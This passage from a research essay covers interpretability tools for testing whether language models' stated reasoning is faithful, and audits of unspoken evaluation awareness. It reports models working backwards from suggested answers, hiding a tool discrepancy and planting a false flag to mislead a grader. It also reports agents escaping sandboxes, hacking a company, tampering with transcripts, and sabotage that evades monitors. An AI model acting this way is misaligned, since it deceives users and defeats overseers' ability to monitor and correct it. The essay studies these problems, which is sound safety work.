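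An explanation given after an answer can also be accurate. In another case, Haiku read about a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and when it had to choose one more symptom to ask about, it chose visual disturbances. The graph passed through features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt didn't name. Inhibiting those features made Haiku ask about loss of appetite instead, which fits the gallbladder and bile-duct disorders it had also represented. Haiku had named preeclampsia in its written rationale, so its stated reason matched an important part of the computation.

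### Working backwards from a suggested answer

The mathematics cases involve reasoning that Haiku wrote before its final answer. In the faithful case, it had to find the square root of 0.64. It wrote that the square root of 64 is 8, and the graph showed it computing that root. When the researchers changed the answer the user suggested, Haiku still computed 8 and reached the correct result, sometimes after second-guessing itself.

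Haiku can't directly compute the cosine of 23,423. In one response it claimed to have used a calculator, but it didn't have one. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, so Haiku was probably guessing. Lindsey and colleagues accept that the method could have missed a calculation or a statistical preference for certain digits.

In the most informative case, Haiku had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, but the user claimed to have calculated the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes the answer 4. In the graph, the user's 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5 fed into features for dividing by 5, which promoted the 8 in "0.8". Haiku had worked backwards from the suggested answer to find an intermediate value that would produce it.

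Checking the answer might not have exposed this, because the true cosine, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8. But when the researchers changed the suggested answer, Haiku's reasoning consistently ended at the new one. Inhibiting the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 also moved the response away from 0.8.

This comes close to establishing all three claims for a single answer. Haiku represented the suggestion and the division, inhibiting them changed the value it wrote, and its reasoning presented that value as a cosine. A hint experiment on text alone could have shown that the suggestion mattered, but the graph also shows where it entered the reasoning and how the model used it. The graph also illustrates Zaman and Srivastava's point that a hint can work through the written steps, since 0.8 does lead to 4.

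The trace doesn't explain why Haiku used the suggestion at all. The method takes attention as given, so it can trace information from the 4 the user suggested but can't show why the model attended to it. The researchers also chose the prompt with a clear idea of what they would find, which makes this easier than an audit where nobody knows what to look for.

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in the best cases the graphs capture only a small part of the computation. The published examples are selected successes, so they can show that a model sometimes reasons backwards from a suggestion but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

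### A hidden objective in the graph

Lindsey and colleagues also traced the original model from the auditing game. One feature represented the reward-model biases described in the invented Oxford study. It was active for all 100 questions they tested as short chats, but for only one of the same questions without the chat format.

The J-lens readings did not show whether this constant activity reflects a working objective or only a residue of training. The researchers inhibited this feature and related ones. After writing a one-line poem, the model tended to add a rhyme about the task, one of the habits that, according to the documents, reward models prefer. Inhibiting the features cut the probability of this from about 48 to 12 percent. After a list of law schools, 42 percent of sampled continuations advised calling 911 about crimes and 56 percent urged the user to vote. Inhibition reduced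 these figures to 6 percent and zero.

When asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate", but here the path from the bias features was weak. Stronger paths ran directly from ordinary recipe features to "chocolate", which suggests that training had also produced a separate habit of recommending chocolate. Even so, inhibiting the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables". A single answer can therefore depend on both a general objective and a narrow habit, and an explanation that names only one of them is incomplete.

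The transcoder, like the SAE that helped the automated auditors, had been trained on text that included the incriminating documents. This may explain why it had such a convenient feature, but not why inhibiting that feature changed the model's behaviour.

### The rigged calculator

The explanation examined with the addition graph was harmless, but in a 2026 case the mismatch affected what a user could believe about a tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a test in which a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to run code to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the tool's different result. The system prompt stated that tool outputs were hidden from the user for security reasons, but it also included an instruction to report results accurately.

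NLA descriptions suggested that Opus had computed 491 before calling the tool and later returned to that value. The researchers built an attribution graph as a more resource-intensive check. Features for "ends with 91" were active while Opus read the original problem. When Opus wrote the final answer, it drew on both its earlier result and the tool's, and the "ends in 91" feature outweighed the "ends in 92" feature.

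The two methods analyze the activations differently, so their agreement is reasonably good evidence for where the number came from. Inhibiting the "ends in 91" features would be a stronger test, because Opus should then output 492 if the graph is right.

The graph explains why Opus answered 491 better than it explains why Opus didn't mention the discrepancy with the code's output. The sum was correct, and a user might have welcomed the correction if Opus had disclosed it. Without this disclosure, the user could easily think that the code had confirmed 491. The NLA descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where Opus gave the answer, not before it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as a sign that the model noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. Finding out why Opus left the discrepancy out would require tracing the computation at the points where Opus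 could have mentioned it.

### Matching circuits with the written reasoning

These cases depended on people who could recognise a backwards calculation in a large diagram. Ameisen and colleagues tried several ways of grouping features automatically, but none could handle all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method to reduce the work of grouping and labelling, though a person would still have to compare the result with the text.

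Other researchers skip the labels and train a classifier on the shape of the graph. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, built a graph for each reasoning step of Llama-3.1-8B and summarised it with measures such as its density and number of active features. Their classifier predicted whether a step was wrong, with these AUROC scores:

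| Task | Graph classifier | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic arithmetic | 0.925 | 0.765 |
| Boolean expressions | 0.759 | 0.588 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.702 | 0.626 |

To catch 95 percent of the wrong steps, the classifier would also flag 37 percent of the correct ones in arithmetic and about 80 percent in the other two tasks. The signs of error differed between tasks. In a few cases, the researchers used the graphs to choose individual features and corrected the model's mistake by changing them, which is evidence that those features contributed to the mistake.

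A wrong step can still faithfully describe a bad calculation, so this classifier doesn't detect unfaithfulness. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) classifies graphs from models that answer using retrieved documents, and finds that correct answers have deeper, better-connected graphs than "unfaithful" ones. This comparison doesn't isolate the honesty of the stated reasoning either.

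Shen and colleagues come closest to automating the comparison. They measure the distance between a graph of the model's circuits and a graph of the written reasoning. To choose which tokens to trace, they first discard those in each sentence that the model was nearly certain to write. They then replace each remaining token with an alternative, let the model rewrite the rest of the sentence, and measure how much the meaning and later predictions change. They include only the few most influential tokens in the circuit.

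The final distance combines the mismatch in the sentences' content with the mismatch in the links between sentences. In the researchers' analysis, justifications invented after the fact correlated more strongly with the content mismatch (0.58) than with the link mismatch (0.22). Chains whose steps didn't properly follow from one another correlated more strongly with the link mismatch (0.61) than with the content mismatch (0.24).

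The detector was tested on chains of thought from Llama-3.1-8B in FaithCoT-Bench, covering logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biology. For each measure, the table compares the detector with whichever of 11 other methods scored best. F1 combines the share of flagged chains that are unfaithful with the share of unfaithful chains that the detector flags.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Best other accuracy | F1 | Best other F1 |
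|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 69.0% | 57.5% (adding mistakes) | 60.8% | 59.4% (language-model judge) |
| TruthfulQA | 78.0% | 68.0% (Zhao and colleagues) | 71.5% | 67.3% (language-model judge) |
| AQuA | 77.0% | 73.7% (language-model judge) | 72.8% | 70.3% (language-model judge) |
| HLE-Bio | 78.0% | 70.2% (language-model judge) | 79.7% | 76.2% (answer tracing) |

The detector leads in every comparison, but by only 1.4 to 4.2 points on F1. The figures for AQuA and HLE-Bio may be swapped, because they are reversed in the paper's ablation study. The samples are also small. Angdembay and colleagues report 40 HLE-Bio chains per model, and an accuracy of 78 percent on 40 cases has a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

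A larger problem is what the detector learns. Its training loss is

loss for a chain labelled faithful = distance

loss for a chain labelled unfaithful = max(0, m − distance)

where m is a chosen margin. Training pushes the two graphs apart whenever a chain carries the unfaithful label, whatever the reason for the label. The score is therefore partly a learned prediction of human judgement, not a pure measure of mismatch. Among the other methods, only Zhao and colleagues' is also a classifier trained on labelled graphs. A classifier trained on the middle-layer activations alone would help show whether the circuits add anything.

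The labels are also limited because annotators relied on visible signs in the text. They would probably have labelled the cosine answer faithful, and the benchmark would then have penalised a detector that flagged it as unfaithful. The detector may also be detecting wrong answers rather than unfaithful reasoning, a weakness that Angdembay and colleagues found in other methods on this benchmark. Even their strongest text-based detector, a prompted GPT-4o-mini, had an AUROC of 0.830 on correct answers but 0.679 on wrong ones.

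### Cost, missing steps and long reasoning

Tracing only selected tokens greatly reduces the memory and time the method needs. Shen and colleagues' detector used about half as much peak memory as Zhao and colleagues' method, which ran out of memory on two of the four datasets even on a chip with 80 gigabytes. The detector also cut running time by 68 percent on TruthfulQA and 47 percent on AQuA.

The saving makes omissions harder to find, because each circuit includes only features at the selected tokens of its own sentence. A suggestion in the user's prompt can affect those features, but it can't appear in the circuit as their source. In the cosine case, the circuit might include the division by 5 but not the 4 the user suggested.

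Long chains of thought are also hard for people to trace. Lindsey and colleagues say a trained reader can often spot the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours, before any follow-up tests. But each graph explains only one output token, so at one to two hours per graph, tracing every token of a 2,000-token chain of thought would take 2,000 to 4,000 hours. Zhao and colleagues deliberately avoided advanced reasoning models, whose searching and backtracking can obscure the individual steps.

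Even a complete set of graphs would inherit the replacement model's errors. Ameisen and colleagues tested whether changes to the replacement model had the same effects as matching changes to the original model. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graph estimated how strongly one feature influences another fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72 between its estimates and the effects of actual ablations.

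Transcoders can also leave out steps without visible error. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests them on a small artificial network whose computation is known. The transcoder reproduced the network's behaviour but represented a multi-step calculation as a sum of one-step shortcuts. The usual penalty on feature activity can encourage this, because one early feature that writes to many later layers may incur a smaller penalty than several features in sequence. Preliminary evidence suggests that similar discrepancies occur in real language models.

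A transcoder that skips an intermediate step could make a faithful explanation look invented when the model both used the step and mentioned it. Ameisen and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when a model had to match Copenhagen with Denmark. Separate transcoders for each layer showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder merged them into the first layer. This made the graph easier to read but hid an interaction between the Copenhagen and Denmark features. When the two kinds of transcoder disagree about a step, researchers have to intervene in the original model to test whether it uses that step.

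Researchers outside Anthropic can now run such comparisons with an open library called Circuit Tracer. According to Neuronpedia, an online platform for exploring model features, the library supports both kinds of transcoder and works with small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. For longer reasoning, researchers can first use a method that needs less compute, such as the repeated sampling in *Thought Branches*, to find the sentence where the answer changes. They can then focus the graph on the token where the model commits to a value, as with the 8 in "0.8".

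## Audits of deployed models

In most of the experiments so far, researchers planted the cause they were looking for or chose a question whose solution steps they could check. When a developer audits a model before release, nobody knows in advance what the audit should find. Many of these audits look for evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. If its chain of thought never mentions the suspicion, a reader can't take it into account.

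### Features for fakery in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Developers report their pre-release tests of a model in a system card. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes an early attempt to audit a leading commercial model through its internals. In tests of its behaviour, Sonnet 4.5 often remarked that the scenario looked staged. The researchers wanted to know whether it also recognised tests without saying so, and whether this recognition improved its behaviour.

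In one audit, researchers trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and compared a version from early in post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant) with the final one. They ranked the features by how much their average activation had grown between the two versions. On honeypots, which are staged scenarios that tempt the model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself, the feature labelled "fake or suspicious content" grew most. Features for fictional content, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety also grew on tests of misbehaviour. Feature activations hardly changed on ordinary documents.

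For the honeypots, the researchers measured the features only on the prompts, so the features can't have been responding to the model's remarks about a test. But the lists of fastest-growing features also include sexual role-play, fragments of words and the colons in a data format. The researchers chose four features that fitted a suspicion of testing and labelled them by hand, so the ranking is more useful for finding candidate features than as proof.

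A second comparison used only the scores that each version gives to possible next tokens:

amplified score = final score + α × (final score − earlier score)

If the final model gives "test" a score of 1 and the earlier one gives it −1, then with α at 1 the amplified score is 3. Sampling from these scores exaggerates whatever training changed. The amplified model said more often that a scenario was a test, and often said so earlier in its response. In one example, it called the scenario a test when Sonnet 4.5 itself hadn't. This suggests that training had made the model more inclined to suspect a test, even on prompts where it didn't mention one.

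To test whether awareness of being tested affected the model's behaviour, the researchers steered it away from 14 directions at every token. Ten were SAE features. The other four were differences in activations between paired opposite prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". On 100 honeypots, the unedited model mentioned a test more than 80 percent of the time and never misbehaved. Steering away from any of the 14 directions made it mention tests less, and steering away from some of them also made it misbehave, in at most 8 to 9 percent of cases. Steering with ten random features at the same strength produced no misbehaviour.

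Given that control, the largest effects are unlikely to be due to chance. But the researchers tuned the steering strength to make its effects as visible as possible without garbling the output, so the percentages don't show how often an unsuspecting Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave.

It is also unclear what the steering removed. Anthropic acknowledges that a direction might combine awareness of tests with ethical behaviour, but thinks this less likely because neither the paired prompts nor the features seem to concern right and wrong. This defence is rather weak for the "fake or suspicious content" feature, which promotes the words "fraud" and "suspicious". If steering makes a model worse at recognising fraud, the model might go along with it whether or not it suspects a test. The paired prompts don't have this problem. Steering away from "fictional" and towards "real" also increased several kinds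 of bad behaviour in longer, multi-turn audits.

One response comes close to showing that a model left a cause out of its stated reasoning. Without steering, the model refused to delete incriminating files and didn't mention a test. When the researchers steered it away from "undergoing testing" and towards "having a conversation", it deleted them. But the steered model wrote nothing about whether to delete the files, which is unusual even when it misbehaves without steering. Anthropic accepts that the steering may simply have damaged the model's reasoning.

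The researchers also took ten unedited responses to each honeypot from the earlier version of the model, which mentioned tests less often, to find out how much the features matter in ordinary use. Among the responses that didn't mention a test, the four features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. Unspoken awareness of being tested, as these features measure it, therefore explains little of the variation in the model's behaviour between runs.

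The effect also depended on the scenario. On 50 prompts about sabotaging research, steering raised misbehaviour from zero to a few percent, but on a set about financial crimes it stayed at zero. The final model did not behave worse in any of the experiments than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved on about 11 percent of the honeypots. Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests, but notes that this needn't involve a plan to deceive, since recognising a test might just remind the model of its principles.

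### Replies in the wrong language

The Sonnet researchers already suspected evaluation awareness because the model kept mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had fewer clues when early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. They used an NLA to describe the model's activations. When the model replied in Russian, the descriptions repeatedly included the idea that the user's first language was really Russian, long before the model wrote anything.

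The mention of vodka in the prompt does not seem to have triggered the Russian reply. The descriptions mentioned Russian before the model reached that word, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They then checked five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned the right language well before the switch and hardly ever mentioned any other foreign language.

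Such an early and persistent guess suggested a fault in the training data. The researchers suspected that some examples had prompts translated into English but replies left in the original language. A model trained on these pairs would learn to search English prompts for faint signs of another language. The researchers checked the data and found such examples.

Finding the faulty training examples is unusually good support for an internal reading, because the reading led to a prediction about the training data that could easily have been wrong. Retraining without those examples would show whether they caused the replies. The descriptions may still have been wrong about the user. If an activation encoded only "a Russian reply comes next", an NLA might write that the user is Russian, and the researchers would have found the same data.

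In another case, Opus 4.6 repeatedly worked out the correct answer to a maths problem, 24, but repeatedly wrote 48. Its chain of thought was sound but didn't determine the answer it gave. The researchers suspected that the model had memorised problems with wrong answers, and they used NLAs to investigate. They report that the NLA descriptions helped trace this behaviour, like the language switching, to its origin in the training data.

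### Awareness that the model doesn't state

Auditors can check a guess about training data against the training files, but they have no similar record of whether a model believed it was being tested. One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will resort to blackmail when told that an engineer named Kyle is about to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined and its reasoning never mentioned a test, but the NLA's descriptions included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

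Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't verify that belief, so they built a score and checked whether it rose and fell when it should. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, leaving out tool calls, and generated a description at each. A language model then flagged the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Descriptions that only noted an exam-like format didn't count. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the language model on 97 percent.

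They then made three comparisons that ought to change how strongly the model suspects a test:

| Comparison | Expected effect on the score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tests against real use | Higher on tests | Above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations; 4% (2 of 50) on internal coding transcripts |
| Steering towards or away from "undergoing testing" | Up or down | Moved as expected on all six evaluations |
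| Rewriting test prompts to look like real requests | Lower | Equal or lower on all 11 evaluations, with several differences within noise |

In seven of the ten evaluations above 5 percent, the model never mentioned a test. Both of the flagged coding transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, so the score probably reflected the topic rather than a suspicion of being tested.

The comparisons vary in strength. One rewrite turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. This makes the prompt more realistic but also removes the exam format, so a tool that only detected that format could pass. Steering towards "undergoing testing" adds a direction built from a prompt that describes a test, so the NLA unsurprisingly detects it. The drop in the score when steering the other way is more informative, because it suggests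 that something along that direction was already present.

The score can't be read as a level of belief. Suppose that the NLA wrongly mentions a test in one description out of a thousand. Checking 50 tokens would then flag this share of transcripts:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ = 4.9 percent

With 200 tokens, the share would be 18 percent, even with the same model. A score of 20 percent therefore doesn't mean that the model thinks there is a one-in-five chance of a test, or even that it suspects a test in a fifth of transcripts. Comparing evaluations that use the same number of tokens avoids most of this problem, which is why the researchers call the score a relative measure. The baseline is also uncertain, because two flagged transcripts out of 50 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 percent. A score just above 5 percent may be no different from the score for ordinary coding work.

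On the blackmail test, the model's responses stated a suspicion of being tested more often than the NLA score detected it. One reason is that the remark takes up few of the thousands of tokens in a response. If it fills 40 of 4,000 tokens, a random sample of 50 misses it about 60 percent of the time. A larger sample wouldn't fully solve this, because the NLA descriptions didn't mention a test even at tokens right next to the remark. Since the NLA missed suspicion that the model had stated in writing, a low score on the other tests is poor evidence that the model suspected nothing.

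An auditor could instead ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the NLA because a question prompts the model to reread the whole transcript and draw conclusions it may not have drawn at the time, and because asking relies on an honest answer. The NLA's verbalizer can also draw conclusions of its own, but this is less of a problem because it receives only one activation, not the whole transcript.

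These results are reasonably good evidence that Opus represented tests as tests without saying so, but they don't show whether this awareness affected what it did. The experiments that tested for such an effect used a different model, Sonnet 4.5, and different tools.

### The false macro flag

Before Claude Mythos Preview was released in 2026, NLAs revealed a related awareness in the model, this time of whoever or whatever would grade its work. During training, the model had to complete a task without using macros, which are stored sets of instructions. It used one anyway, in a script that began by setting a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The model wrote nothing about a grader or about misleading one, but according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the NLAs' descriptions contained reasoning about a presumed grader and presented the variable as a way to mislead it.

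Anyone reading the script could see that the flag was false. The NLA adds the motive, which is also the part that a verbalizer could most easily make up. The variable is at the top of the script, so the model may instead have written it as an innocent reminder of the rule and then broken the rule further down. The researchers could test the motive as they did in the odd-number experiment, by editing the grader out of the description and checking whether the flag disappears.

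The J-lens provides causal evidence similar to that from the Sonnet 4.5 audit. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the readouts during alignment tests, and that removing these representations could bring out malicious behaviour the model had not otherwise shown. The agreement with the SAE results is more valuable because the lens takes its directions from the model's own vocabulary, so nobody had to label them. But the readouts also mark a response as fictional when the model plays a character other than Claude, so removing "fictional" might remove the sense of playing a part as well as the suspicion of a test.

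### Later audits in 2026

Anthropic has continued to examine its models' internals before release, and the results still suggest that the models can recognise tests without saying so. *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning*, a commentary, cites the system card's finding that in about 29 percent of test sessions, Mythos Preview internally represented that it was being tested but didn't mention it. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish tests from real use internally, and that this had affected its behaviour only modestly so far.

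Mythos 5 followed in June. *claude fable 5*, an online copy of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, states that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internals indicated awareness that these were transgressions. Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the same card reports hidden awareness of grading in about 24 percent of training episodes in coding environments where the grader was easy to exploit, and in about 3 percent of real use. This awareness affected how the model presented its work, such as how much it hedged, but not the code.

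Digital Applied also describes a test of how much oversight depends on written reasoning. In the most realistic software benchmark, a monitor that read the chain of thought caught all the sabotage. When a short addition to the prompt stopped the model from narrating its actions, 9.2 percent of sabotage went undetected. A chain of thought can help a monitor but may give no protection when the model can do the task without writing one.

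The most recent figures are for Mythos 5.2, released in November. The forum writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, describes how Anthropic produced them. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. These are the shares of transcripts that reached 6:

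| Model | Transcripts scored 6 or higher |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5 | 32% |

These percentages can't be compared with the 29 percent for Mythos Preview or the 24 percent for Mythos 5, which measure different things in different settings.

cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in either direction or size. That is a serious gap. By the scoring rule, in 43 percent of transcripts the awareness shaped something that the model did, but that something could be extra caution, a refusal to take part or better-hidden misconduct. The connection is also a judge's reading of the transcript and the internals together, so it is weaker evidence of a cause than the steering experiments on Sonnet 4.5.

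In an outside test, peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) added one line to a honeypot prompt, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the share for Fable 5.1 fell only from 57 to 53 percent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the result probably applies to Mythos 5.2 as well.

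peralice calls the work very tentative. It used a single environment and a line chosen because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier tests. Being told about a test may also affect a model differently from working it out. Still, the drop is large, and it makes unspoken awareness more worrying, since a model that privately reaches the same conclusion might behave better for the same reason. peralice's method can't detect when that happens, and Anthropic's readouts of awareness don't measure the change in behaviour. Running both on the same transcripts would be much more informative than either alone.

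### Monitors in production

Anthropic has also moved these tools from occasional audits into everyday use. In a December 2026 update on his team's priorities, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey wrote that the company now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Compute is one obstacle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it infeasible to run an NLA on every token of even a single large training run, but expect that probes and SAEs could require little enough compute. It would be sensible to scan everything with a probe and run an NLA only on what the probe flags, although the NLA would then not describe anything the probe missed.

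False alarms are another obstacle. At the 4 percent rate found in the coding transcripts, a monitor checking a million conversations would wrongly flag 40,000 of them. The production monitors may raise fewer false alarms, since they don't have to use the 50-token rule.

Training can also change the readouts a monitor relies on. In the J-lens paper, Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even without interruptions, and words such as "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its readouts. Removing the representations of these words undid most of the improvement. The experiment also shows that a developer can alter the readouts just by training what the model would say about itself. A developer who trained a model until its readouts looked good might get reassuring words without better behaviour, and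 would need a separate test to find out.

### How much outsiders can check

Most of the detailed results here come from one company studying its own closed models. Outsiders can check the methods more easily than the findings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and NLAs for several open models, and anyone can use the J-lens on open models through Neuronpedia. But repeating the Russian case would require an early version of Opus 4.6 and its training data, neither of which is public. Readers also cannot tell how many NLA readings were unhelpful before one led to the faulty data.

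A company's finding is more credible when it runs against the company's interests. Anthropic had little to gain from reporting that Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested, since this weakened the company's own safety evidence. A claim that this awareness has had only modest effects is more convenient for the company and deserves a closer check. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

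The evaluation group METR saw material that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of that report. In a review published in October, METR agreed that the risk from misalignment was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But the withheld examples led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Outside evaluators usually get less access than that. For its pre-release assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access through an interface that included the model's visible reasoning. For Mythos 5.2, METR again relied on interface access and information from Anthropic, which could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Both assessments were about the models' ability to do AI research. This access may be enough for that purpose, but it wouldn't let anyone check a claim about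 activations.

Outsiders can still find behaviour that needs explaining. In 9 of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test, the UK AI Security Institute observed Mythos 5 taking unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines what the behaviour reveals about the model, and was published alongside an independent report. The institute's report makes it harder to dispute what the model did, but readers have to rely largely on the developer for answers that depend on the model's internals.

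Even investigators working on site at OpenAI had no readings of the models' internal features. In July 2026, agents running a cybersecurity benchmark there escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026) recounts in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI, working mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. The agents had looked into ways to fake or delete their transcripts. METR found small-scale tampering in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated and couldn't rule out that it had missed more skillful tampering.

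Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91 pages or OpenAI's 51. By the time of the investigation, METR couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Even with access, the tools might not have helped much. Henry quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments and long chains of thought. However, in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Neel Nanda, named the Sonnet 4.5 work as one of the case studies that had influenced his approach.

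An outside evaluator could check some of Anthropic's claims without receiving a model's weights. The evaluator would mix real requests with realistic tests and have Anthropic run its tools on them without telling it which were which. The evaluator could also choose control directions for steering and specify in advance what result would count against the claim. Anthropic would still run the tools, but it could not choose the examples or decide afterwards what counted as a success.

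## Whether features mean what their labels say

Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 relied on features that researchers had labelled by hand, such as "fake or suspicious content". If a label is wrong, an auditor can accuse a model of hiding a reason it never had. Suppose a feature labelled "religious prejudice" is active when the loan model rejects an applicant, and the chain of thought discusses only debt. The chain of thought would seem to omit a reason, but if the feature is active on any mention of a place of worship, its activity shows only that the model read such a mention in the application.

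### Reasoning features and trigger words

Several studies have reported SAE features for reasoning, found by comparing activations on chains of thought with activations on ordinary text. But chains of thought also have their own vocabulary, such as "wait" and "let's", and a feature that detected only those words would look the same in this comparison. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tries to distinguish features that detect reasoning from those that detect only its vocabulary.

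They used SAEs for six open models. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they chose the 100 features that best separated reasoning from web text, as measured by

d = (average peak on reasoning − average peak on web text) / standard deviation

A feature's peak is its highest activation in a 64-token passage. The average d of the chosen features was between 0.68 and 1.04, which is medium to large by the usual conventions.

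The researchers then took the words that most strongly activated each feature and inserted them into the web text. They tried single words, short phrases, and words with their usual context, and classified each feature by its strongest response. The table pools the 14 combinations they report in most detail, each with 100 features.

| Response to the inserted words | Size of effect (d) | Share of features |
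|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 44% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Negligible | below 0.2 | 26% |

Ma and colleagues count the first three rows together and report that 45 to 90 percent of features respond to inserted words, depending on the combination. This somewhat overstates their case, because taking the strongest of several attempts makes small effects more likely to appear by chance, and a feature that responds slightly to "therefore" may also track something deeper. Counting only large effects gives 23 to 66 percent, which is still enough to make "reasoning" a doubtful label for many features.

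Next, they tested up to 20 of the features that had resisted the inserted words in each combination. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, looked at where each feature was active, guessed what it detected, and wrote two kinds of counterexample. One was text without any reasoning that raised the feature's activation above half its maximum on the original samples. The other was a paraphrase that kept the reasoning but lowered the activation below a twentieth of that maximum. None of the 248 features passed this test. Many were active on phrases that open an explanation, such as "Let's break down" or "The problem asks".

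This test is hard to pass, because a capable model had up to ten rounds to find a failure. It would be useful to know how many features with uncontroversial labels, such as the one for apostrophes, would pass it. Ma and colleagues also tested features one at a time, and they accept that a model's reasoning may be spread over many features.

Some features should respond to inserted words, as a feature for stated religion should when someone inserts "church". But the labels that matter most in a search for omissions are abstract, such as suspicion of a test or intent to conceal, and features with those labels could be responding only to stock phrases common in writing on those subjects. Before reporting that a model privately suspected a test, an auditor could insert "hypothetical scenario" into ordinary emails and reword the staged prompts, then check whether the feature responds to the words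 or the situation.

The researchers also strengthened three of the features in Gemma-3 12B to see whether its reasoning changed. They describe the changes as minimal, but accuracy on the science questions of GPQA fell from 37.9 percent to 13.6 percent with one feature and 20.2 percent with another. Guessing among four options would give 25 percent, so strengthening the features probably damaged the model's ability to answer at all, which makes the experiment poor evidence about what the features represent.

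### Why sparsity favours catchphrases

Ma and colleagues trace the problem to the penalty that makes an SAE sparse. In their simplified model, an activation during reasoning has two parts. One is a cue, such as "wait", which always points in the same direction. The other is the reasoning itself, which differs from passage to passage and is spread over n directions. The size of the penalty depends on α, the weight on feature activity in the SAE's loss. Even if the dictionary has a feature for every one of these directions, the penalty lowers each feature's value by α/2 and sets any value smaller than α/2 to zero.

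With α at 0.2, as in the loan example, the cutoff is 0.1. A cue of strength 1 survives as 0.9. Reasoning of the same overall strength, spread over 400 directions, puts only about 0.05 into each, so nearly all of it disappears. If b is the strength of the reasoning part, the share of its squared length that survives is on average no more than

√(2/π) × e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = α√n / 2b

For b = 1 and α = 0.2, this limit is 5.4 percent with 400 directions and 0.3 percent with 900.

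The theoretical model leaves out that a real SAE also learns its directions during training, and the researchers use the theorem only to motivate their experiments. Still, the theorem explains how an SAE could learn a clean feature for the phrase "after careful consideration" but no usable feature for the reasoning that follows it.

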